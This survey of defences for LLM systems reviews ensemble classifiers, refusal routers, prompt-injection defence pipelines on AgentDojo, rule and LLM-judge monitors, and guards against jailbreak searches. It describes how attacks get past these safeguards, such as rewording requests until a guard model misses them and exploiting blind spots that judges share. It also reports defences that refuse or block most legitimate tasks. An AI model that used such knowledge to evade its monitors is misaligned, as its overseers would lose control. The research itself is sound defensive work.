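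Chai and colleagues' detector of harmful posts uses the open LLM LLaMA to write several rewordings of each incoming post. Five classifiers (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT) score the original and every rewording, and the system takes a weighted average of all the scores. The rewordings are meant to remove the particular words that fool a classifier while keeping the post's meaning, which the attacker also has to preserve. With four rewordings, each post would need a call to the LLM and 25 classifier runs.

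The researchers tested their basic design, without adversarial training or learned weights, on 6,425 tweets about news events, some of which spread rumours. They also ran an older system, ARText, which combines adversarial training with a vote among the same five classifiers but uses no rewordings. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better.

| Defence | Character edits | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Mixed attack |
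|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 56.9 | 58.3 | 43.6 | 75.0 |
| BERT, adversarial training | 50.6 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 63.4 |
| ARText: five models, adversarial training | 24.2 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 27.0 |
| BERT with rewordings | 16.0 | 16.4 | 23.3 | 31.9 |
| Five models with rewordings | 12.1 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Adversarial training alone helped BERT only modestly, while combining it with an ensemble of five models helped much more. The comparison did not include a plain vote among five models without adversarial training, so it does not show how much of the improvement depends on that training. When the system already used rewordings, adding the other four models gained one point against synonym swaps and twelve against the mixed attack, which changes the most influential parts of a text at several levels.

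A second experiment comes closer to separating the effects of the components. The full system also had learned weights and adversarial training, and it had trained on the first three attacks but not on the mixed one.

| Version | Success of known attacks | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.6% | 13.2% |
| No adversarial training | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Fixed weights for the five models | 11.8% | 14.8% |
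| XLNet as the only classifier | 13.6% | 23.1% |
| BERT as the only classifier | 14.9% | 30.7% |

With XLNet as the single classifier for comparison, adversarial training and the additional models each add about three points against known attacks. Against the new attack, adversarial training adds 3.6 points and the additional models add almost ten. This is the clearest evidence that an ensemble helps most against attacks the models were not trained on. The size of the benefit depends on which single classifier is used for comparison, since BERT alone does much worse than XLNet.

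The system gives less weight to rewordings on which the five classifiers disagree, and to classifiers whose scores vary widely between rewordings. A small neural network then refines the weights using labelled examples. Training both this network and the classifiers on attacked posts, instead of only the classifiers, lowered the success rate of the new attack from 13.9% to 13.2%. Disagreement cannot reveal an attack that fools all five classifiers with high confidence, because their scores then agree.

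Shared errors also weaken the mathematical argument for adding more votes. Chai and colleagues show that an average of n scores gives the right label with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/(nδ²). Here σ² is the variance of each score, and δ is the distance between the expected score and the threshold for flagging a post. This bound rises towards certainty as n grows, but it requires uncorrelated errors. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the bound becomes:

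1 − σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) / δ²

With σ² = 0.04, δ = 0.3 and n = 5, the guarantee is 91% for uncorrelated scores but 73% for scores with a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more scores cannot raise the guarantee above 78%. Rewordings of one post are likely to produce correlated scores, as are classifiers with similar training.

### Choosing one detector instead of voting

A system can also try to pick the model most likely to be right. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, built three defended versions of the LLM Llama 3 8B for answering questions and checking facts:

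- **Entropy-based.** This version refuses a question if the model spreads its probability over too many possible first words of the answer.
- **Uncertainty-based.** The researchers trained this version to state whether it is sure of its answer, and it can refuse when it is not.
- **Geometric.** This version removes the strongest common pattern from the model's internal values, to make small changes of wording less influential. It never refuses.

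A small neural network, the router, chooses one of the three versions for each question. It uses 31 measurements, including the number of words, the spread of probabilities and whether the versions agree. These measurements come from all three versions, so routing still requires running all of them. An alternative is to take a weighted average of the three.

On FEVER, a test of factual claims, character and synonym attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time against the undefended model. The rate was 33.2% for the geometric version, 29.9% for the weighted average and 13.2% for the router. The router also had the lowest rate on two of the three other question sets, and the weighted average did slightly better on the remaining one.

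Those rates depend heavily on refusals. The router refused 81% to 97% of attacked questions, and Abouzaid and colleagues calculate accuracy only for the rest. On attacked FEVER claims, it answered 19% and got 89% of those right, which is 17% of all the claims. The geometric version answered every claim and got 76% right. The router is therefore good at blocking suspicious input, but it is a poor choice for a service that needs to keep working for people who make typos.

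On unaltered FEVER claims, the router refused 14% and was right on 95% of the rest. It therefore answered 82% of all claims correctly, the same as the geometric version alone, but gave far fewer wrong answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, it refused 22% of unaltered questions and answered 69% of all questions correctly, compared with 79% for the geometric version.

In this study, the researchers tested adversarial training only as a competing defence. They used FreeLB, which makes small changes to word embeddings during training. It raised accuracy under attack from 24% to 67% on FEVER but lowered it from 48% to 22% on a set of common-sense questions. Abouzaid and colleagues suggest that training on small numerical changes does not reliably prepare a model for changed letters and words. They did not adversarially train any of the three versions in the hybrid or test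 the versions in pairs, so their results cannot show whether such training would improve the router or whether two versions would have been enough.

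## Experiments that add and remove defences around language-model agents

The classifiers in the previous sections make one decision about each text. An agent works through a task in steps, and the result of each step becomes part of the input for the next. If a defence changes a file name or deletes a sentence early on, the task can fail several steps later, when a tool or another defence needs the original text.

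### Thirteen defences in 66 variants

In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) combined 13 defences against indirect prompt injection through tool results, such as the text of an email the agent opens.

- Nine defences change or filter the text that the model reads. For example, Spotlighting inserts marker characters into untrusted text, Delimiters puts boundary signs around it, and Paraphrasing rewrites it.
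- Two limit what the agent can do. ToolFilter reduces the set of available tools, and TaskShield checks each proposed tool call against the user's request.
- Two, PromptArmor and CommandSans, clean the results that tools return.

Both cleaners had done well alone in their developers' tests. PromptArmor asks a general-purpose LLM to check a tool result for injected instructions and copy out any it finds. A program then deletes the matching text. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates below 1% with three OpenAI models. CommandSans uses a small classifier to identify which tokens belong to instructions to an AI system, and removes all such instructions, harmful or harmless. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) reports that its best version cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 34.7% to 3.5% without significantly reducing the number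 of tasks completed.

Chen and colleagues ran their main test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model. Choosing one to four of the 13 defences in every possible order would give 19,045 pipelines. The researchers picked five pipelines of four defences and tested them along with every shorter pipeline made by leaving defences out. Including the undefended agent, this made 66 variants. Each variant went through the same 280 runs, 40 without an attack and 40 for each of six types of fixed attack. The main test therefore took 18,480 runs, and further tests brought the total to 26,222.

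Leaving a defence out does not change the order of the others, so the main test never includes the same set of defences in two orders. The evidence on order comes from smaller tests described below.

### Four defences against two

The table shows the undefended agent and four of the pipelines. Latency is the mean time for a task without an attack.

| Pipeline | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Tokens, relative to no defence | Latency |
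|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% | 1.00 | 15.2 s |
| Delimiters, ToolFilter | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% | 0.60 | 22.6 s |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor | 57.5% | 70.8% | 2.9% | 2.03 | 545.6 s |
| TaskShield, CommandSans | 50.0% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 3.03 | 934.7 s |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield, CommandSans | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 3.14 | 10.8 s |

The four-defence pipeline tied for the lowest attack success rate, 0.0%, but completed only two of 40 ordinary tasks. Delimiters with ToolFilter completed 31, and only one of 240 attacks (0.4%) succeeded against it. This smaller pipeline also used fewer tokens than the undefended agent, probably because ToolFilter leaves fewer tool descriptions in the agent's prompt.

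The four-defence pipeline was even faster than no defence, probably because many of its runs ended early, since the most common symptom of failure was a malformed tool call. A pipeline's latency is therefore hard to interpret without its task completion rate.

The longest times are also hard to interpret. TaskShield with CommandSans took over 15 minutes per task, while PromptArmor with CommandSans took about three minutes despite using more tokens, so delays at the service hosting the model may explain part of the difference. The CommandSans stage in these pipelines makes LLM calls and, by itself, nearly triples token use. Das and colleagues designed the original as a small, fast classifier, which might add much less overhead.

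### Why a broken agent looks secure

An injected instruction does harm only if the agent can carry it out, which usually requires the same kind of tool call as a legitimate task. A pipeline that stops the agent from producing valid tool calls therefore blocks both attacks and legitimate tasks.

In the same study, the researchers also ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with no defences. It completed 5.0% of ordinary tasks and no attack succeeded, the same results as for the four-defence pipeline. The researchers left it out of the main comparison because it was too poor at calling tools for the attacks to work.

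To detect this problem, Chen and colleagues also measured the share of attacked runs in which either the attack succeeded or the agent called any tool that changes something, such as one that sends a message or edits a file. The share was 53.9% for the undefended agent and 47.9% for Delimiters with ToolFilter. It was zero for the four-defence pipeline, although many of the legitimate tasks require such calls. A value of zero strongly suggests that the agent has stopped working, but the measure cannot be used as a security score because it counts authorised changes as well as harmful ones.

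The apparent advantage of the four-defence pipeline also disappeared when the researchers wrote attacks with knowledge of each complete pipeline and its order. In 100 runs per pipeline, the attacks written for the four-defence pipeline succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 14.0% when the researchers replayed them against the undefended agent. The corresponding rates were 8.0% and 18.0% for Delimiters with ToolFilter, and 11.0% and 44.0% for TaskShield with CommandSans. All three pipelines still gave some protection, but far less than they had against the fixed attacks.

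The agent with four defences must have been working more often in this test than in the main one, since 39% of its runs included a successful attack or a state-changing call. The share was 31% for Delimiters with ToolFilter. The larger pipeline had lost most of its usefulness without making the agent safer against an informed attacker. An automated search, limited to five attempts per task, also got past each of the three pipelines on one in eight or one in ten tasks.

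### How stable the figures are

With 40 ordinary runs per variant, one task changes the completion rate by 2.5 points. The 77.5% for Delimiters with ToolFilter is one of the best of 66 results, so some of it is probably luck. Of the six other pipelines that pair ToolFilter with one other defence, five completed between 50% and 65% of tasks, and the one with TaskShield completed 20%.

A second sample supports this suspicion. The researchers ran three variants on another set of tasks of the same size and published the combined results, from which the new results can be calculated. In the new sample, the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks with Delimiters and ToolFilter, and 77.5% with no defence. Under attack, it completed about 54% with the pair and about 59% with no defence. The pair therefore seems to reduce completion of ordinary tasks by closer to 15 percentage points than the 2.5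 points in the main test. The success rate of attacks against the pair stayed at 0.4%.

The four-defence pipeline's drop in task completion depends heavily on the model, so the 5% figure does not apply to agents in general. In the combined sample, the pipeline completed 6.3% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 47.5% with Qwen-Max and 50.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even the two higher rates are 30 points or more below the undefended agent, and Delimiters with ToolFilter did better than the four-defence pipeline on every model, so the ranking holds.

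*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks on teams of agents running a nuclear power plant and found that the same set of guardrails lowered attack success for one model and raised it for another.

### Losses that no single defence causes

The 66 variants include every subset of the four-defence pipeline, so they show how the damage builds up. The table compares each defence running alone with the pipeline running without it.

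| Defence | Tasks completed with this defence alone | Attack success | Tasks completed by the other three | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 67.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| PromptArmor | 72.5% | 9.2% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| TaskShield | 57.5% | 0.8% | 52.5% | 2.5% |
| CommandSans | 72.5% | 8.8% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

The undefended agent completed 32 of the 40 tasks, but with all four defences in place it completed only two (5%). Used alone, the defences reduced the number of completed tasks by 5, 3, 9 and 3. If they caused failures independently, the agent would still complete about 16 tasks with all four. Even if each defence made the agent fail a different set of tasks, it would complete 12. At least 10 of the 30 lost tasks therefore come from the way the defences affect one another.

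The loss in task completion is hard to predict from the number of defences. With Spotlighting and CommandSans, the agent completed only 20% of tasks, but adding PromptArmor between them raised this to 52.5%. CommandSans lowered completion by 7.5 percentage points when used alone and by 52.5 points when added to the other three defences.

The table also shows that most of the protection comes from TaskShield, which on its own let through two of 240 attacks. Adding the other three defences stopped those two but lowered the task completion rate by 52.5 points.

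Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about interactions by reading the records of the 38 failed tasks. For each task, they compared the full pipeline with the individual defences and the shorter pipelines.

| Cause of failure | Tasks |
|---|---|
| One defence caused the same failure when used alone | 6 |
| The failure appeared only when the defences' restrictions combined | 18 |
| An earlier defence changed or removed information that a later one used | 12 |
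| Unclear | 2 |

Interactions therefore account for 30 of the 38 failures, or 79%. In one banking task, for example, the agent could still select the right tool with each defence alone, but the full pipeline changed the model's input so much that its output was no longer a valid tool call. Three of the researchers assigned the labels and settled disagreements by discussion, so the exact split involves some judgement. The audit covers one pipeline with one model, chosen because it had failed so badly.

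### How one defence breaks another

The researchers then switched the agent's model to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and looked for specific mechanisms by changing one thing at a time in individual tasks. They made 20 paired comparisons, some of which repeated the same task. These are enough to show that a mechanism exists, but too few to estimate how common it is. The researchers found three types of problem.

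Paraphrasing a request can lose information the agent needs. In a Slack task, the agent had to post "Hi, can everybody write me their favorite hobby in DM?" in the channel with the most members. The Paraphrasing stage changed "can everybody write me" to "could everyone send me". The agent posted the reworded message in the right channel, but failed the task because it required the exact text. Giving both the agent and TaskShield the original request solved this.

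The same task also failed for another reason. The agent had read four membership lists and correctly chosen the channel with four members over those with two, one and one. TaskShield did not receive the lists, so it could not confirm the choice and blocked the message. It allowed the message once the researchers supplied the lists, and blocked it again when they removed only the lists. This failure occurs even when TaskShield is the only defence, so combining defences is not always the cause.

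In an office task, the agent had to copy the seven-character title "Help me" from one file to the end of another. The pipeline applied two defences in the wrong order. Spotlighting adds an eight-character marker after each word, and CommandSans ignores any text shorter than eight characters.

1. The title has seven characters, so CommandSans would normally leave it alone.
2. Spotlighting ran first and added two markers, which made the title 23 characters long.
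3. CommandSans now examined it, treated "Help" as an instruction to an AI system, and deleted it.
4. The agent wrote " me" in the second file.

With CommandSans first, the short title passed unchanged, Spotlighting then marked it, and the agent wrote "Help me". The result was the same in three repeats. In a different task, with Spotlighting first, the markers made the names "Emma" and "Johnson" long enough to trigger cleaning. The task still succeeded, but it took 28 model calls instead of the 22 with CommandSans first. The order of the defences can therefore change the number of model calls without changing the outcome.

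Changing the order of defences doesn't always help. When the researchers combined PromptArmor and CommandSans, both orders deleted details the task needed. A version in which each defence worked on the original text and a program merged their edits also deleted needed details.

Spotlighting also added its marker to the file number "3". The agent passed the altered number to a tool, which reported that no such file existed. Exempting file numbers from marking solved the problem. Exempting them only from the later cleaning by CommandSans did not, because CommandSans could no longer recognise the marked number as a number.

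One defence can also delete text that another has added. The Delimiters defence puts markers around untrusted text to show the model where it begins and ends, and CommandSans removed some of them. In one travel task, only 18 of 26 tool results still had both markers. When CommandSans cleaned only the text between the markers, all 26 results kept both. In a banking task, CommandSans deleted all 13 reminders of the user's request that another defence, SandwichPrevention, had added after the tool results. Keeping the reminders out of CommandSans's input preserved them and avoided 13 cleaning calls.

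### What the repairs recovered

The researchers repaired three pipelines so that later stages kept more of the original information, then reran the main test on them. They did not change the order of the defences or their rules for allowing or blocking.

| Pipeline | What the repair kept | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield, CommandSans | The source and location of each cleaned text | 5.0% → 35.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
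| Paraphrasing, FocusAgent, SandwichPrevention, TaskShield | The user's original request | 32.5% → 40.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |
| Delimiters, ToolFilter, CommandSans | The signs around untrusted text | 50.0% → 52.5% | 3.3% → 0.0% |

The repaired four-defence pipeline performs much better than the original, but still worse than the pipeline without CommandSans, which completes 57.5% of tasks and lets 0.4% of attacks succeed. The third pipeline also completes fewer tasks than Delimiters with ToolFilter did in the same test. When a pipeline performs badly, trying it with one stage fewer takes less work than repairing the connections between stages, and may work better.

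Chen and colleagues also drew 11 rules from their experience, such as keeping the user's original request available at every decision and never rewriting file numbers or paths. They gave the rules to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had it repair six two-defence pipelines that they had not used to develop the rules. The table gives the share of tasks completed before and after the repairs.

| What Codex had to work with | No attack | Under attack |
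|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 66.7% | 60.1% |
| The defences' source code | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Source code and examples of past repairs | 91.7% | 78.8% |
| Source code and the 11 rules | 100.0% | 87.2% |

The test used only eight tasks per pipeline, so the 100% is based on at most 48 ordinary runs. No recorded attack succeeded even before the repairs, so the test could hardly have detected a repair that weakened a defence. When Codex had only the source code, its repair cut one pipeline's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 100% to 71.4%. The rules prevented this, so they are useful partly because they leave a working pipeline alone.

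### Filtering text and limiting actions

The main test contains 13 pairs in which both defences change or clean text, and 13 in which one defence is ToolFilter or TaskShield, which limit actions. Attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time against the text-only pairs and 1.7% against the others. Completion rates dropped by similar amounts in the two groups, to 19.8 and 16.0 points, respectively, below the better member of each pair.

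Nearly all the difference between the two groups of pairs comes from the individual defences they contain, rather than from combining different kinds of defence. On average, attack success was only 0.5 points lower for pairs that limit actions than for their better member alone, and 0.3 points lower for text-only pairs. ToolFilter alone had an attack success rate of 4.2%, and its six pairs in the action-limiting group averaged 3.1%. TaskShield alone had a rate of 0.8%, and its seven pairs averaged 0.4%.

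This evidence supports limiting actions somewhere in the pipeline, as the consent rule did when it stopped the deletion in the earlier email example. But the experiment includes only one defence of each kind, and other tool filters or action checkers may do worse.

Redesigning the whole agent restricts its actions further but has greater drawbacks. Chen and colleagues also tested CaMeL, which separates the agent's plan from the untrusted data it reads. In the attacked runs, CaMeL allowed no attack to succeed and no state-changing calls. However, it completed only 30% of ordinary tasks, took 143 seconds per task and used almost five times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

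In a separate experiment on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025, *Indirect Prompt Injections*) found a smaller interaction between two defences, a Minimizer and a Sanitizer. The Minimizer removes unnecessary data from what the agent sends to tools, and the Sanitizer removes suspicious instructions from what the tools return.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
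|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 0.0% |

If the two defences caused failures independently, about 62.5% of tasks would still succeed with both in place. The measured figure is close, at 58.4%, so the losses here mostly just add up. The Sanitizer had already stopped every attack in the test, so adding the Minimizer lowered task success by 16 points and brought no measurable protection. The Minimizer might still limit the damage from an attack that the Sanitizer misses, but this benchmark contained no such attack, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the benchmark's attacks too weak.

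### The credit due to one stage

The change measured when a stage is removed depends on which other stages remain. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gives an example from a system that looks up building regulations before answering questions, where attackers plant false passages among the documents. A defence that filters the retrieved passages contributed 0.435 when used alone and 0.148 when a second defence also checked the answers, because the second defence would have rejected many of the same passages.

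Testing every combination avoids this problem. It takes eight configurations for three stages and 16 for four. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *PACE*, using 1,167 cases to test a system that checks an agent's tool calls just before they run. Most of the protection came from checking the effects of each call against what the user had authorised, while a different component, which they call boundary adaptation, did the most to control refusals. An operator who measured only attack success might have dropped that component as useless.

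Even with a complete set of combinations, the result depends on what "removed" means. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied this in Barbican, a cascade that screens tool calls. Its last stage is a classifier that receives only the prompts that earlier stages found doubtful. When they switched the classifier off, the number of changed decisions among 25,000 prompts depended on what then happened to the doubtful prompts:

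- 674 decisions changed if the system provisionally allowed them.
- 135 changed if the system left them unresolved, which normally means blocking them.
- 12 changed under the system's own emergency rule, which treats them all as malicious.

The researchers then kept the classifier stage but replaced its verdicts with a constant answer, first always "malicious" and then always "benign". This showed that the classifier could affect at most 152 decisions, all of them about attacks. Other rules blocked the remaining doubtful prompts regardless of its verdict. A perfect classifier at this point in the pipeline could therefore do no better than one that always returns "malicious".

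A much stronger classifier in the same stage changed only 16 decisions. When it was used in an earlier stage, where it helped decide which prompts were doubtful, it changed 1,015, and the cascade caught more attacks with fewer false alarms. An operator who wants to improve a cascade should therefore check which decisions a stage can change before switching to a better model.

Few published evaluations report enough detail for such a check. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences, 16 of which had been tested by removing or isolating a stage to measure its contribution. Only one evaluation fully explained what happened to the inputs of a removed stage, and none reported how many of those inputs were attacks.

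### Which control covers which risk

Operators who can use only some of the controls also need to know which risks remain. OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for LLM applications. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested five of these risks on four versions of a simulated chatbot. One had no defences. Another had a refusal filter based on eight text patterns typical of known attacks. A third had budget controls, which limited the length of replies and the choice of model and allowed at most five requests per second. The last had both of these defences, plus a login for the list of tools and a filter that removes passwords and personal data.

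Maiorano sent 17 test prompts in several variations and counted the responses that revealed a weakness.

| Risk | No defence | Refusal filter | Budget controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected access to tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leak of the chatbot's instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
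| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The refusal filter removed the findings it was meant to remove, and only the full set of controls protected the tools. The budget controls did surprisingly well, given that they ignore what a prompt asks for. The test sent all its prompts from one address in quick succession, so the limit of five requests per second blocked many of them, including those for jailbreaks and data leaks. An attacker who sent prompts more slowly would not have triggered the limit. If the operator later raised it for heavy users, the leaks would return, even though the controls meant to prevent them had not changed.

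Maiorano next checked whether the results held when the attacks were reworded. The new test used 60 attack prompts and five paraphrases of each, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with requests spaced far enough apart to stay below the rate limit.

| Version | Original prompts blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal filter | 6 of 60 | 5 of 300 |
| Budget controls | 0 of 60 | 0 of 300 |
| All controls | 6 of 60 | 5 of 300 |

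The refusal filter blocked four of 20 original jailbreak prompts and five of 100 paraphrases. It blocked two of eight original attempts to extract the chatbot's instructions and none of 40 paraphrases. The filter missed 80% of the original jailbreaks in this larger set, although it had looked perfect on the 17 prompts. The full set of controls did no better than the filter, because its login and data filter do not refuse chat messages. In an earlier run without pauses between prompts, the rate limit alone had raised the block rate to at least 98%.

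These numbers are small. The chatbots were simple programs with fixed replies, so ten repetitions of the first test gave identical counts. The experiment is more useful for showing how to assign credit than for measuring how well such controls work on real systems.

Maiorano also placed Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full set of controls, found the same block rates, and concluded that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable in this set-up. However, the test counted only error codes and replies containing the filter's fixed wording as blocks, so it would have missed any refusal that Gemini phrased differently.

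## Measurements of whether defences fail together

Removing a stage from a pipeline shows how much that stage contributes, but not which attacks it misses in common with the others. Two studies from 2026 measured this directly. Yang gave the same agent actions to a rule-based filter and several LLM judges, with no attacker trying to evade them. The rate at which the rules and a judge both missed was close to the product of their separate miss rates, as it would be if they failed independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran automated jailbreak attacks on seven safeguards, first one at a time and then assembled into a pipeline. The pipeline let through more attacks than expected from the separate tests, and it refused far more harmless requests.

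### Rules and judges on the same harmful actions

In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands, database queries and web requests. The correct verdict for 560 of them was "block". The rule-based filter compares the text of each action with 174 search patterns. It is part of a program that checks an agent's actions before they run, and Yang reports that such a check typically takes a few milliseconds. The four judges were GPT-5.5 and the Claude models Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

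The filter and the judges could each return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". "Review" refers the action to a person and counts as a catch in the table. A warning does not stop an action, so Yang counted both "allow" and "warn" as misses.

| Pair | Attacks missed by both, out of 560 | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 8 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 8 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 10 | 13 |
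| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 6 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 43 | 10 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 5 | 1 |

Only seven attacks, or 1.3%, got past both the rules and Opus, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 2.6%. If their misses were independent, the expected rate would be 1.4%. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the attacks, so on the same assumption 1.1% would get past both. The measured rate was 5.2%, with an interval from 3.5% to 7.4%.

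Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three test sets. Pairing it with any of the other judges gave the equivalent of 1.3 to 1.4 independent stages, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for two Claude models. Pairing it with the rules gave the equivalent of 1.8.

LLM judges also make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine LLMs from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, *k* judges with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent votes.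 The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

### Extra rules that added no coverage

The rules were weakest on a test set about cloud services, where they missed 46 of 87 attacks. Yang tested an extra pack of rules for this area, written without using that test set. The pack cut the filter's own misses by 20% to 25%, depending on how Yang counted "review", but it caught none of the attacks that got past any group of three judges. In the cloud set, it caught 17 attacks that the original rules had missed, but each of the four judges had already caught all 17.

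*AgentTrust*, a second report by Yang (2026), offers a likely explanation. Some harmful actions contain telltale text, such as a command that makes stored files public, but others look the same as legitimate ones. A command that reads a stored password may be part of debugging or of a theft, and a rule that blocked the theft would block the debugging too. On the cloud set, the pack raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to 56%, but it did not change the share for databases, monitoring or software packages, where more depends on intent. LLM judges gave the correct verdict about 84% of the time. The new rules therefore helped with attacks that the judges usually identified too.

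A stage that misses most attacks can still catch some that other stages miss. The blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of attacks but stopped two that all three Claude judges missed. A stage's own miss rate is therefore a poor guide to its value in a pipeline. The cloud pack is only one example, though, and rules written for the attacks that judges miss might do better.

### What counts as catching an attack

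GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 attacks, while the other judges did so for between 2 and 17. If a person checks these actions and stops them, GPT-5.5 misses 1.4% of attacks, by far the fewest of any judge. If nobody checks them, it misses 9.8%, slightly fewer than Opus at 10.9%, while Haiku misses 13.6% and Sonnet 19.1%. The table shows how much adding a stage to the three Claude judges helps in each case.

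| Pipeline | Attacks missed if "review" is a catch | Attacks missed if "review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude judges | 26 | 32 |
| With GPT-5.5 | 5 | 19 |
| With the 50-pattern blocklist | 24 | 30 |
| With the 174 rules | 4 | 4 |
| With the 174 rules and the cloud pack | 4 | 4 |

A fourth judge is almost as useful as the rules on the lenient count, but on the strict count the pipeline with the fourth judge misses nearly five times as many attacks as the one with the rules. The choice of count also affects whether an operator should add more judges. On the strict count, the rules with any single judge missed 7 to 14 attacks, while all four judges together missed 19. On the lenient count, the rules with any single judge missed 2 to 10, and the four judges missed 5.

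Yang found five conclusions that changed in this way, and in each case the lenient count favoured GPT-5.5. A judge that answered "review" to everything would have a perfect lenient score. This can happen in practice, because the program Yang describes returns "review" whenever its judge is unreachable. The right count depends on whether a reviewer is available and how often that person decides correctly, and Yang had no data on either.

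### How far the result extends

Yang's project built two of the three test sets, and the rules had an advantage on both. The team had tuned the rules on one set, which has 129 attacks. For the other, which has 344, it had added a rule whenever a case exposed a gap. The rules missed about 6% of the attacks in each of these sets, compared with 53% in the cloud set. The cloud set alone had too few attacks to show whether the attacks missed by rules and a judge overlap less than those missed by two judges.

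A test on harmful shell scripts from another research team gave a weaker result. The rules missed 431 of the 558 scripts, and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On the scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still complemented a judge better than a second judge did, but the failures of the rules and the judge were far from independent.

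Even on the original data, Yang could not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. Before rerunning the judges, Yang had set a range of values that would count as practically independent, and none of the four rules-and-judge pairs met that standard. Failing to detect a correlation is a weaker result than showing independence, especially for the rules and GPT-5.5, because only two attacks got past both.

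The pattern of overlap stayed the same in a repeat with an older version of Sonnet, although that judge's own scores changed. There was still much overlap between judges and hardly any between judges and rules. The older Sonnet missed 21 attacks instead of 95, but raised 76 false alarms on 379 harmless actions instead of 4. Yang also found that an older version of Opus had answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to the newest version. In 36 of them, the substitution was visible only from the model name recorded with each reply, so a tester who did not save it could unknowingly combine results from two models.

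### Seven safeguards under attack

Yang's study used the same attacks against every defence, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a separate search against each safeguard. They tried to obtain 100 harmful behaviours from each of two older open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat. The search was a genetic algorithm that recombined framing sentences into fluent prompts and kept those most likely to make the model comply. It typically tried 720 prompts per behaviour. They repeated every search three times with different random starting points, and an LLM grader decided whether each answer was harmful.

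The table gives the results for Vicuna, which refuses harmful requests less readily than Llama-2. The last column comes from 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | What it does | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with unusual tokens | 74% | 8% |
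| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's internal values near its input | 75% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads internal values halfway through the model | 73% | 26% |
| Priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Combines answers to altered copies, like SmoothLLM | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | Screens the prompt and the answer | 3% | 26% |

Only the guard model gave strong protection, and the perturbation vote gave a little. The other five defences did not measurably change attack success, although three of them increased refusals of harmless prompts.

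The guard model's result depended on the kind of attack. In a further test, an attacking LLM read the model's replies and rewrote its own prompts. It made 24 attempts per behaviour, a thirtieth as many as the genetic algorithm, but succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the genetic algorithm's framing sentences look like a jailbreak to a guard, whereas the LLM reworded the request itself until it seemed harmless. This attack did worse than the genetic algorithm against all the other safeguards, probably because it made far fewer attempts.

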